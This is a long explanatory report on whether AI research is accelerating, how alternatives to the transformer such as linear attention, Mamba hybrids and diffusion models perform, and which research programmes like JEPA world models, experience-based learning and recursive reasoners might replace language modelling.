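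The loop is probably weaker than 0.56, because the fourfold gain applies only to human work and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. If human work accounts for a third of research spending, making it four times as productive raises total research input only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. The feedback would then need to be about five times stronger to sustain itself, which matches the low end of Naam's range of five to ten.

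However, the conclusion depends heavily on r. Epoch AI's central estimate for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, not threefold. If research input triples every year, tenfold progress makes r about 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15% per point to 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. That estimate is also an average since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think each new point of capability now helps research more than earlier ones did, so the current figure may be higher.

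Experiments suggest that AI agents doing AI research quickly run out of easy improvements. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people's returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run, so other agents might do better, and results might be better on other tasks.

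AI may also produce a temporary spurt of growth by improving only the parts of research it is good at. For example, if software uses chips at 50% of their peak speed, optimization can at most double its speed. Several such gains in quick succession could look like the start of runaway growth, until the parts AI had not improved became the bottleneck.

Revenue adds another feedback loop, because more capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening within AI companies. This loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but it faces the same limits on money and construction as the growth of total compute.

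Outside observers were also cautious before the latest company figures appeared. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

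## How do alternatives to the transformer perform?

The strongest alternatives to the transformer are hybrids, which keep some attention layers and replace the rest. In controlled tests of models with up to 48 billion parameters, hybrids match or slightly beat transformers and process very long texts several times faster. Models with no attention match transformers on tests of general knowledge but are much worse at recalling details from their input text. Diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once, have matched transformers on some tests at 8 billion parameters. None of these designs has yet shown an advantage as large as the transformer's over the LSTM.

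### What attention costs

For each token, attention produces three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current token's query q by the key k of every earlier token to get relevance scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the values v with those weights:

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = e^(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ e^(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of each key. Researchers call the conversion into weights softmax.

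Attention requires about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens, or half a million for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. The rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to length, so attention is a small part of the computation for short texts. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier studies in which substitutes that use less computation became faster than attention only from about 8,000 tokens.

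Attention also needs a lot of memory. To avoid repeating calculations, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 stores 65,536 numbers per token. At 128,000 tokens, the longest text it accepts, the cache takes up 17 gigabytes, about as much as the network itself. The chip rereads the whole cache for every token the model writes, which makes long tasks slow and expensive.

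### Whether attention has to be quadratic

A cleverer algorithm probably can't stop attention's computation from growing with the square of the input length. Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that no algorithm can compute attention for every possible input of length n in substantially fewer than n² steps, provided the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This unproven but widely used hypothesis is that no method can solve all logic puzzles with k true-or-false variables much faster than trying all 2ᵏ combinations.

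The proof turns a hard search problem into an attention calculation. Take two lists of n vectors made up of zeros and ones, and ask whether any vector in the first list shares at least t ones with any vector in the second. Under the hypothesis, answering this takes about n² steps. Now use the first list as queries and the second as keys, and give each pair a weight of e^(C × shared ones). If no pair shares t ones, every output is at most n·e^(C(t−1)). If some pair does, at least one output is e^(Ct) or more, which is larger as long as e^C exceeds n. Reading the n outputs therefore solves the search problem, so a fast algorithm for attention would also be a fast algorithm for the search. (This is the simplest case, without softmax's division by the total.)

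The bound also applies to approximate answers that must be within a fixed percentage of the true ones. The team proved no bound for softmax attention with a small absolute error. The proof relies on specially constructed inputs, and ordinary text may be easier. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) derives further bounds from a form of the hypothesis that covers randomized algorithms.

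Another option is to replace the exponential in the attention weights with a polynomial. Duman Keles and colleagues show that the running time then grows only linearly with the length of the text. It also grows exponentially with the degree of the polynomial, so a very crude approximation is fast to compute but a close one is slow.

A language model might not need attention at all. But in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) prove, under a similar assumption, that no model with a subquadratic running time can reliably find the most similar pair in a large collection of documents, whereas a transformer can. This applies to every such model, including ones nobody has invented. Few users ask for anything like this, though, and a faster model could make up for some of the difference by writing out intermediate steps, which would increase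 its total running time.

### How models with a fixed-size memory work

Linear attention uses the crudest polynomial. It drops the exponential and weights each value by the plain product of query and key, which allows the sum to be rearranged:

Σⱼ (q·kⱼ)vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q = Sq

S is a grid of numbers whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. For each new token, the model adds vkᵀ to S and multiplies the result by q. It never has to go back to earlier tokens, so the millionth token takes no more computation than the tenth.

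The weakness of this simple version is that it never erases old information. If a story describes a door as red and later as blue, and both descriptions produce the same key, the memory will return a mixture of red and blue. One remedy is to multiply the old memory by a factor α, between 0 and 1, before adding anything new. Another, the delta rule, looks up the key's current value (red) and adds only the difference between the new value and the old one (blue minus red), so the next lookup returns blue.

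The main designs differ in which of these remedies they use:

| Design | Memory after the new token |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + vkᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | αS + βvkᵀ |
| Gated linear attention | S·Diag(α) + vkᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S·Diag(α) + β(v − S·Diag(α)k)kᵀ |

The network calculates α and the update strength, β, from the current token. Diag(α) means that each part of the key has its own α. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention can therefore preserve some features while forgetting others more quickly. Gated DeltaNet has to fade its whole memory at one rate.

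State-space models reach nearly the same formulas from a different starting point. Engineers have long described systems that change over time with a hidden state h, an input x and an output y:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ and yₜ = Chₜ

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, lets these coefficients depend on the current token, so the network can learn to store important words and skip others. Mamba-2 reduces A to a single factor, which gives the formula in the table. Mamba-3 followed in 2026.

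All these designs avoid the LSTM's slow step-by-step training. An LSTM passes its memory through nonlinear functions, but the newer models only multiply the memory and add to it. A chip can therefore combine the updates for a whole block of text and calculate them in parallel.

### Equal on benchmarks, worse at recall

The most careful large comparison of these models comes from Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025), for which he trained 64 models from scratch at Meta. The largest had 8 billion parameters, were trained on a trillion tokens, and cost about $100,000 each. He used the same text for every design, tried two or three learning rates for each model, and gave the three designs without attention equally large memories. He also slightly improved gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet.

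| 8-billion-parameter model | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Questions about a supplied passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (transformer) | 66.9 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
| Gated linear attention | 67.6 | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 68.0 | 63.1 | 61.3 |

On the first two measures, which mainly test knowledge and common sense, all three alternatives beat the transformer. They did worse than the transformer when the answer was in a passage in their input.

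A simpler test exposed a much larger gap. Allen-Zhu gave the models five sentences that each stated a person's year of birth, mixed in unrelated text from Wikipedia, and asked for one of the years:

| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Models without attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 | over 97% | 68.2% at best |
| 4,000 | 94.6% (improved version) | 50.2% at best |

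Four thousand tokens is about six pages. These models start to fail to recall simple facts within a few pages, even though people often promote them for long documents, where their efficiency matters most.

Part of the explanation is that stored items interfere with each other. When a linear-attention model looks up a key, it also retrieves a share of every other value whose key points in a similar direction. Kimi Linear uses keys with 128 entries, which allow at most 128 directions with no overlap. Softmax attention has far less interference because it exaggerates differences between scores. If one token scores 10 and another 5, softmax gives the first about 150 times as much weight, while linear attention gives it twice as much.

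Limited memory can't be the whole explanation, however, because each of these 8-billion-parameter models can hold as many numbers in memory as Llama's cache uses for 512 tokens, which is easily enough for five names and years. Allen-Zhu concludes that the models could store the facts but learn to do so slowly, and he doesn't rule out that ten times as much training would close the gap. A fixed-size memory also has to keep or discard each fact before the question arrives, while attention can search the whole text afterwards.

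This also explains why the popular "needle in a haystack" tests miss the problem. They hide an odd sentence, such as one about a magic number, in a long text. That sentence stands out as worth storing, unlike an ordinary year of birth. The same models scored nearly 100% on these tests at 500 tokens, and some still did at 8,000.

### Why hybrids keep some attention

A hybrid adds back a few attention layers so that the model can search the earlier text exactly. Nvidia's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared models with 8 billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models were weaker than transformers at copying and at looking up entries in a phone book. A hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 standard tests, and the researchers predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast.

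The two kinds of layer seem to do different jobs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the attention layers look up information, while the linear layers help build the query that determines what the attention layers look for. According to *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), replacing the wrong attention layers can harm performance even when the total number stays the same.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reports the largest controlled test of a hybrid. The test compared three models trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. Each had 48 billion parameters and used 3 billion of them for any one token. One model used a memory-saving form of attention in every layer. The other two had three linear layers for every attention layer. The linear layers were Gated DeltaNet in one model and Kimi Delta Attention in the other.

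| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| Average on texts of up to 128,000 tokens | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear matched or beat full attention in every row, though some of the margins are small. In Allen-Zhu's runs, a model's MMLU score moved by two or three points from one checkpoint to the next, so a two-point lead on a single test means little, but the consistency across tests is more convincing. The developers were testing their own design, but their smaller scaling experiments used training settings tuned for full attention, which should have favoured the older design.

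*Kimi Linear* also reports the perplexity of versions of a smaller model with different proportions of attention. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Linear layers per attention layer | Perplexity on unseen text |
|---|---|
| 0 (all attention) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Models with too little attention performed worse than the best mixture, as did the model with only attention. The best mixture's perplexity was only 2% lower than the attention-only model's, so the main argument for hybrids is speed. Kimi Linear processed input about as fast as the full-attention model at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, 2.3 times as fast at 512,000, and 2.9 times as fast at a million. It also generated text up to six times as fast after a million tokens, because three quarters of its layers need no KV cache and the saved memory lets a chip serve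 more requests at once.

Olmo Hybrid, from the non-profit Ai2, is a second close comparison. It has 7 billion parameters and trained on 6 trillion tokens, like Ai2's earlier Olmo 3. Olmo 3 already limited many of its attention layers to a sliding window of recent tokens, and *Olmo Hybrid* describes how the team replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet. The evaluation in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) includes several other models:

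| Model | Design | Parameters | Training tokens | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Transformer | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 54.6 | 30.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Hybrid | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 55.1 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3 | Transformer | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 67.2 | 46.2 |
| Falcon-H1 | Hybrid | 7 billion | 12 trillion | 65.7 | 45.3 |
| Nvidia Nemotron-H | Hybrid | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 54.6 | 37.1 |
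| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Nano | Hybrid | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 25 trillion | 53.2 | 47.3 |
| Falcon Mamba | No attention | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 33.7 | 14.6 |
| xLSTM | No attention | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 18.3 | 3.1 |

Only the first two rows come close to isolating the effect of the design, and the difference between them is small. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Olmo Hybrid also used an improved mix of training data (Ai2, 2026). Ai2 still credits the design for the gain in efficiency and predicts that the saving in training tokens will grow with model size.

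The other rows show that training data can make a large difference. Falcon-H1 and Nemotron-H are hybrids of similar size, but their mathematics scores differ by 11 points. Falcon Mamba did far worse than Olmo 3 despite using nearly the same training compute, but it is an older model trained on different text, so its lack of attention may explain only part of the gap.

Linear attention layers are still improving. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a hybrid model with 80 billion parameters, reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 in test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised mathematics scores by two to six points.

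### MiniMax's return to full attention

In January 2025 the Chinese developer MiniMax released a hybrid model with 456 billion parameters that used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. MiniMax went back to full attention in every layer for its M2 model, released that October.

MiniMax said its hybrids had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks, but larger versions were worse at multi-step reasoning. Linear attention also had less mature software, was more sensitive to rounding errors, and did not work well with common ways of saving computation, such as reusing the results for a passage that many requests share.

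Some theoretical work supports the concern about linked steps. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) analyses a task in which each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. It proves that even exponentially more linear layers add little to what a given number of attention layers can do. A hybrid therefore needs more attention layers to follow a longer chain of lookups. However, *Olmo Hybrid* argues that hybrids can also perform tasks that neither transformers nor purely linear models can.

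Experiments have not settled whether the alternatives perform better than transformers. Allen-Zhu tested two-step questions, such as finding the birth year of someone born in the same year as another person. The hybrids he tried were unreliable, but so were the transformers. The best of them answered about half of the questions correctly, compared with a third for random guessing, so the test could not show which design was better.

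MiniMax's engineering objections look less permanent, since other companies have built the missing software. Kimi Linear came out in the same month as M2 and reached the opposite conclusion. MiniMax itself may not have settled on full attention, because the 2026 paper *MiniMax Sparse Attention* describes a method that attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

### What the leading models use

By late 2026, several leading open models used full attention in only a minority of their layers. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 as examples. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 use linear attention in their remaining layers. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss use sliding windows, so they are still transformers, with modified attention. Nvidia's Nemotron and IBM's Granite use Mamba layers instead, according to Interconnects' *Olmo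 Hybrid and future LLM architectures*.

Kimi K3 is the best evidence that hybrids work at the largest scale. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention in the model. According to Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beats the other models tested. The company reports a gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5-fold over the previous Kimi model. Linear attention accounts for only part of that gain, which also comes from a new mixture-of-experts design and better data.

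No model without attention has come close to this size. The pure Mamba, Hyena and RWKV models that the long-context paper surveys all have fewer than 15 billion parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those are hybrids too.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion changes how a language model generates text. During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to all, and the network learns to predict the hidden tokens from the rest. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, blanks out the others and repeats, so it can finish a passage in fewer steps than there are tokens.

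The best-known open diffusion language model is LLaDA, described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. It scored 65.9 on MMLU, compared with 65.4 for Meta's Llama 3 of the same size, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but it did worse than Llama on some other tests, including common-sense reasoning. Because the two models used different data, the team also trained conventional models on LLaDA's data with up to about 10^23 FLOP. LLaDA improved with compute about as well as the conventional models did.

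The commercial appeal of diffusion models is their speed. Inception Labs' *Mercury* (2025) reports that the smaller of its two diffusion models for programming generated 1,109 tokens per second on an Nvidia H100, and that the models were up to ten times as fast as conventional ones of similar quality. The advantage is probably smaller for a company that serves many users at once, because conventional models then use their chips more fully.

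LLaDA is a diffusion language model, but its network is still a transformer. It attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones, and its attention computation grows with the square of the passage's length, as in other transformers. Diffusion could therefore replace left-to-right generation without replacing the transformer.

### Improvements inside the transformer

Any rival also has to keep up with a transformer that is still improving. A recent example is the Canon layer, which Allen-Zhu tested in the same set of experiments. It gives each token a direct, weighted copy of the three tokens before it:

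h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the network's internal description of token t, and the network learns the weights w. Without such a layer, a transformer needs its full attention mechanism even to pass information from one token to the next.

Canon layers add about 0.1% to the number of parameters. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the transformer with Canon layers matched the ordinary transformer's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. The reduction was 32% at 3 billion parameters and 25% at 1.3 billion. Each training step took 2 to 3% longer, so the compute-equivalent gain at the largest size was about 1.35-fold. Part of this gain may come from how the model encodes word positions, which Allen-Zhu changed at the same time.

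The gain was barely visible in an earlier study that trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a typical size for academic research. Tests at that scale could also miss a promising successor.

Canon layers also affect how rival designs compare. Gated DeltaNet had led the transformer by 2.5 points on MMLU, and adding Canon layers to the transformer raised its score by 1.8 points. They also brought gated linear attention almost level with Gated DeltaNet. Allen-Zhu suspects that the delta rule mainly helps a model use the last few tokens, which a much simpler layer can do. The AliceAI and Kimi results suggest that better memory rules still help, but neither team compared those rules with Canon layers.

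Other researchers are changing how information passes between a transformer's layers. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, which gives every earlier layer the same weight. Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, which let each layer give different weights to the outputs of earlier layers. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) keeps the running total but adds a small memory of earlier layers' outputs, which works much like linear attention. This design had lower perplexity than both Attention Residuals and the standard design at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but nobody has tested it at the scale of Kimi K3.

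These improvements are small compared with the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from that switch in small experiments and estimated a 77-fold gain for larger training runs. Even if the gains from separate improvements multiplied in full, it would take about seven improvements the size of Canon layers to match the 7.9-fold gain, and 14 or 15 to match the 77-fold gain.

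## Which research programmes would replace language modelling itself?

Four research programmes aim to replace language modelling, but none has produced a system that rivals language models at general intellectual work. Their best results are in robot control, mathematical proof and grid puzzles, and one of the four has been argued for but not built.

The programmes also differ in how much of today's technology they would discard. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree, with neural networks at the root, then deep learning, then the transformer. On this view, the useful question about a "new paradigm" is which ancestor it would share with today's chatbots. The essay predicts that human-level AI will use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too.

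### Predicting representations instead of words

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack several things that intelligence requires. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, his main objections are that the models predict likely words without knowing facts, have no grounding in the physical world, and keep no lasting memory of their interactions. He accepts that they are getting very good at writing code, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

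LeCun's position paper, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as a way machines could learn mainly by watching and plan at several levels of detail. JEPA predicts a summary of what will happen rather than the exact words or pixels.

The best-known example is a video model from Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how it learns:

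1. The software cuts a video into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 by 16 pixels, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder, E, turns the visible blocks, x, into lists of numbers, known as representations.
3. A second network, the predictor P, guesses the representations of the hidden blocks from their positions, Δ.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, Ē, calculates the representations of the complete video, y.
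5. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the difference, ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁, over the hidden blocks.

A model that predicts pixels has to estimate where every leaf on a tree will be. A JEPA can omit the leaves from its representation and keep the path of a moving ball, which is easier to predict and more useful.

But the encoder can also leave out everything by giving every video the same representation. The prediction error is then zero, and the model has learned nothing. The slow copy in step 4 is meant to prevent this, because training cannot directly adjust the target to make it easier to predict. *LeWorldModel* (2026) still describes existing JEPA methods as "highly prone to collapse".

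To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of video of robot arms. This predictor estimates the representation of the next frame from the current scene and a possible action. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome is close to the picture's representation.

The system controlled robot arms in two laboratories where the team had collected no training data. It completed 65 to 80% of the pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, according to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). It also planned up to 30 times as fast as Nvidia's Cosmos, a model that generates video. These results are good for so little robot data, though both laboratories were controlled settings.

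The video training used much more data, over a million hours of footage. That is nearly 60 times the roughly 17,500 hours a four-year-old has seen if awake for 12 hours a day. V-JEPA 2 is therefore weak evidence that predicting representations brings machines close to children's learning efficiency, which is one of LeCun's reasons for wanting a new design.

### World models in 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds systems that predict the consequences of actions, called world models. The company raised $1.03 billion when it had no product or research result of its own, as LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* points out. The funding therefore shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works. The company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that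 it "starts with fundamental research" and won't have a product within months.

Published research has made progress on planning. *H-JEPA* (2026), whose authors include LeCun and his AMI colleague Michael Rabbat, stacks several JEPAs so that each predicts further ahead than the one below. In the four-level version that *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes, one prediction covers 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps of the environment, depending on the level. The top level plans a route to the goal, and its predicted states become targets for the next level down. The bottom level carries out ten steps, then the whole system plans again.

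This worked better than planning at a single level and took less computation. The search still needs a lot of computation, because each level starts with 25 to 800 candidate action sequences and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds, although it can stop early. *H-JEPA* also improved planning on recorded videos of real robots, but had yet to test whether the gain carried over to controlling a physical one.

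*LeWorldModel* instead describes a small world model. It has 15 million parameters, trains on a single graphics chip and plans up to 48 times as fast as world models built on large pretrained networks. Its results on simple control tasks are competitive.

When hidden causes affect the result, a JEPA that predicts one outcome for each action tends to predict the average of what could happen. Another paper, by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun, offers a remedy, which Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* explains with the example of a boat crossing a river. If the boat steers left and ends up two metres further downstream than predicted, the system adds the same two metres to its prediction for steering right to estimate where the boat would have ended up.

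This assumes that the effects of steering and current simply add, which is nearly true over short periods. If the period is a tenth as long, each effect is a tenth as large, but the interaction between them is a hundredth as large. Over longer periods, the interaction matters and the correction becomes less reliable.

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May showed current models to be brittle. Researchers also disagree about whether world models should avoid generating pixels. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that generates images and video and keeps improving with more training compute. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, predicts changes in an internal representation but then turns them back into video so people can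 compare the prediction with what happens.

The programme combines easily with the language models it is supposed to replace, which is a more basic difficulty for it as a successor. Both networks in V-JEPA 2 are transformers. Assran and colleagues also connected the encoder to a language model, and the combination set records for its size at answering questions about videos, including 84.0% on the PerceptionTest benchmark. LeCun's company might therefore end up improving language models' vision and planning. The robot results give no evidence that a JEPA could write software or prove theorems without a language model.

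### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, object to training AI to imitate people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the best human text is running out and that a system trained this way will struggle to discover what no person knows. They also criticise training in which people score answers by how good they look, since a recipe can impress a reader and still produce a bad cake.

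Silver and Sutton propose an agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience, perhaps for years. It would act, observe the results and receive rewards based on real-world measurements. A health assistant's reward, for instance, might depend on its user's sleep and heart rate. The agent would also learn to predict the consequences of its actions so that it could plan.

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, shows how this can work without human examples. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of all the reward it can expect from situation s. When it moves to situation s′ and receives reward r, it updates the estimate:

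V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ, usually just below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If the new situation is better than expected, the agent raises its old estimate. It can make these corrections after every step for as long as it runs, so training never has to end.

The essay's main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took days, while human contestants have nine hours.

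Silver has since worked on systems that learn the learning rule itself. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), he, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind let many agents play video games and adjusted their shared learning rule. The resulting rule beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of 57 Atari games and also worked well on games not used to develop it. Silver later left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Sutton has presented OaK, an as yet undemonstrated design for an agent that keeps building new skills and concepts.

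Proofs and video games have a big advantage over most real-world tasks because a computer can score them instantly. A company strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and then nobody can be sure why.

Rewards also carry little information. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit, however long the attempt was, and if the agent succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.01 bits per attempt. A language model, by contrast, gets a correction for every token it reads. It therefore makes sense to imitate first and learn from experience afterwards. AlphaProof did this, starting from a pretrained language model, and developers of reasoning models do the same. Silver and Sutton may be right that the next gains will come from experience, but those gains could come without replacing language models.

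### Small recursive reasoners

Other researchers think the problem is how language models reason. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed amount of processing before it produces a token. To do more, it has to write out intermediate steps. Recursive reasoners instead pass their internal state through the same small network many times.

Guan Wang and colleagues at the start-up Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. It has two parts, a fast one that updates several times and a slow one that then updates once, loosely inspired by the different rhythms of the brain. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the idea later that year in *Less is More*. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has just two layers, which it applies to a question x, a draft answer y and a scratchpad z:

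1. Update the scratchpad from all three, z ← f(x, y, z), six times.
2. Update the answer from the scratchpad, y ← f(y, z).
3. Repeat both steps three times, then start another round from the improved answer, for up to 16 rounds.

One round applies the two layers 21 times, which is equivalent to a network 42 layers deep. The model needs very few parameters because it reuses the same ones each time.

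The main test was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The foundation also ran both models on puzzles it doesn't publish.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, developers | ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-2, developers | ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize |
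|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40% | 32% | 5% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 40% | 8% | 6% |

At the time, these scores were higher than those of several language models thousands of times larger. But ARC Prize found in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) that the two-speed design contributed little to them. An ordinary transformer of the same size, run in the same outer loop, came within about five points of HRM. The loop mattered far more, since letting the model revise its answer once raised the score by 13 points compared with no revision.

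HRM's developers trained it on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers, and on many other puzzles. When ARC Prize removed the other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so HRM got most of its score by practising on the puzzles it was about to solve. This is allowed, and adapting quickly to a new problem is useful, but it is different from a general reasoning skill that carries over to new tasks.

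Neither model can hold a conversation or use general knowledge. The most useful lesson from them is that repeated revision can substitute for size on some problems. Developers can apply this to transformers, and the recursive models are already built largely from transformer parts.

### A brain-like learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes expects a much sharper break from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that they will never be able to do things like founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. Since people can do such things, he reasons that some algorithm can too. He takes the human brain as evidence for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that he thinks language models lack.

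The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of around 100 million similar units. Byrnes sees it as one general learning algorithm, simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, and people with the same brain design as their ancestors on the savannah later invented farming, computers and rockets.

In his view, language models get nearly all their ability by imitating human text, which brings fast progress up to the level of human knowledge but much less beyond it. Brains learn differently. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language, which a language model trained without any grammatical text would not do.

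Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system of this kind would take a thousandth of the compute that language models used in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so his figure would be around 2.5 × 10^21, or 1/200,000 of the compute used for Grok 4. One RTX 4090 gaming graphics card running at its full general-arithmetic speed could do this in about a year, and 25 of them could do it in two weeks, roughly as long as Byrnes expects training to take.

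He also expects progress to be sudden. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he thinks it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He argues that anything that could hold it back later would also have stopped it from becoming impressive. One objection is that someone would have found such a powerful method already. Byrnes replies that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can go unnoticed for a long time, and that the Riemann hypothesis remains unsolved despite years of effort.

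This programme has no results to report. Byrnes writes that nobody knows how the cortex works and that existing simulations of it are toys. He hopes both remain true until researchers know how to make a cortex-like system safe.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, mainly doubts that a new paradigm would arrive suddenly. He expects developers to start with a crude version, combine it with language models and run it on huge clusters. That first version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take years of ordinary research. He gives a 3% chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100 chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI.

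Greenblatt also thinks a simple core can take a long time to find. He says that someone could explain how modern language models work in about 30 pages, but that developing them took many years of research.

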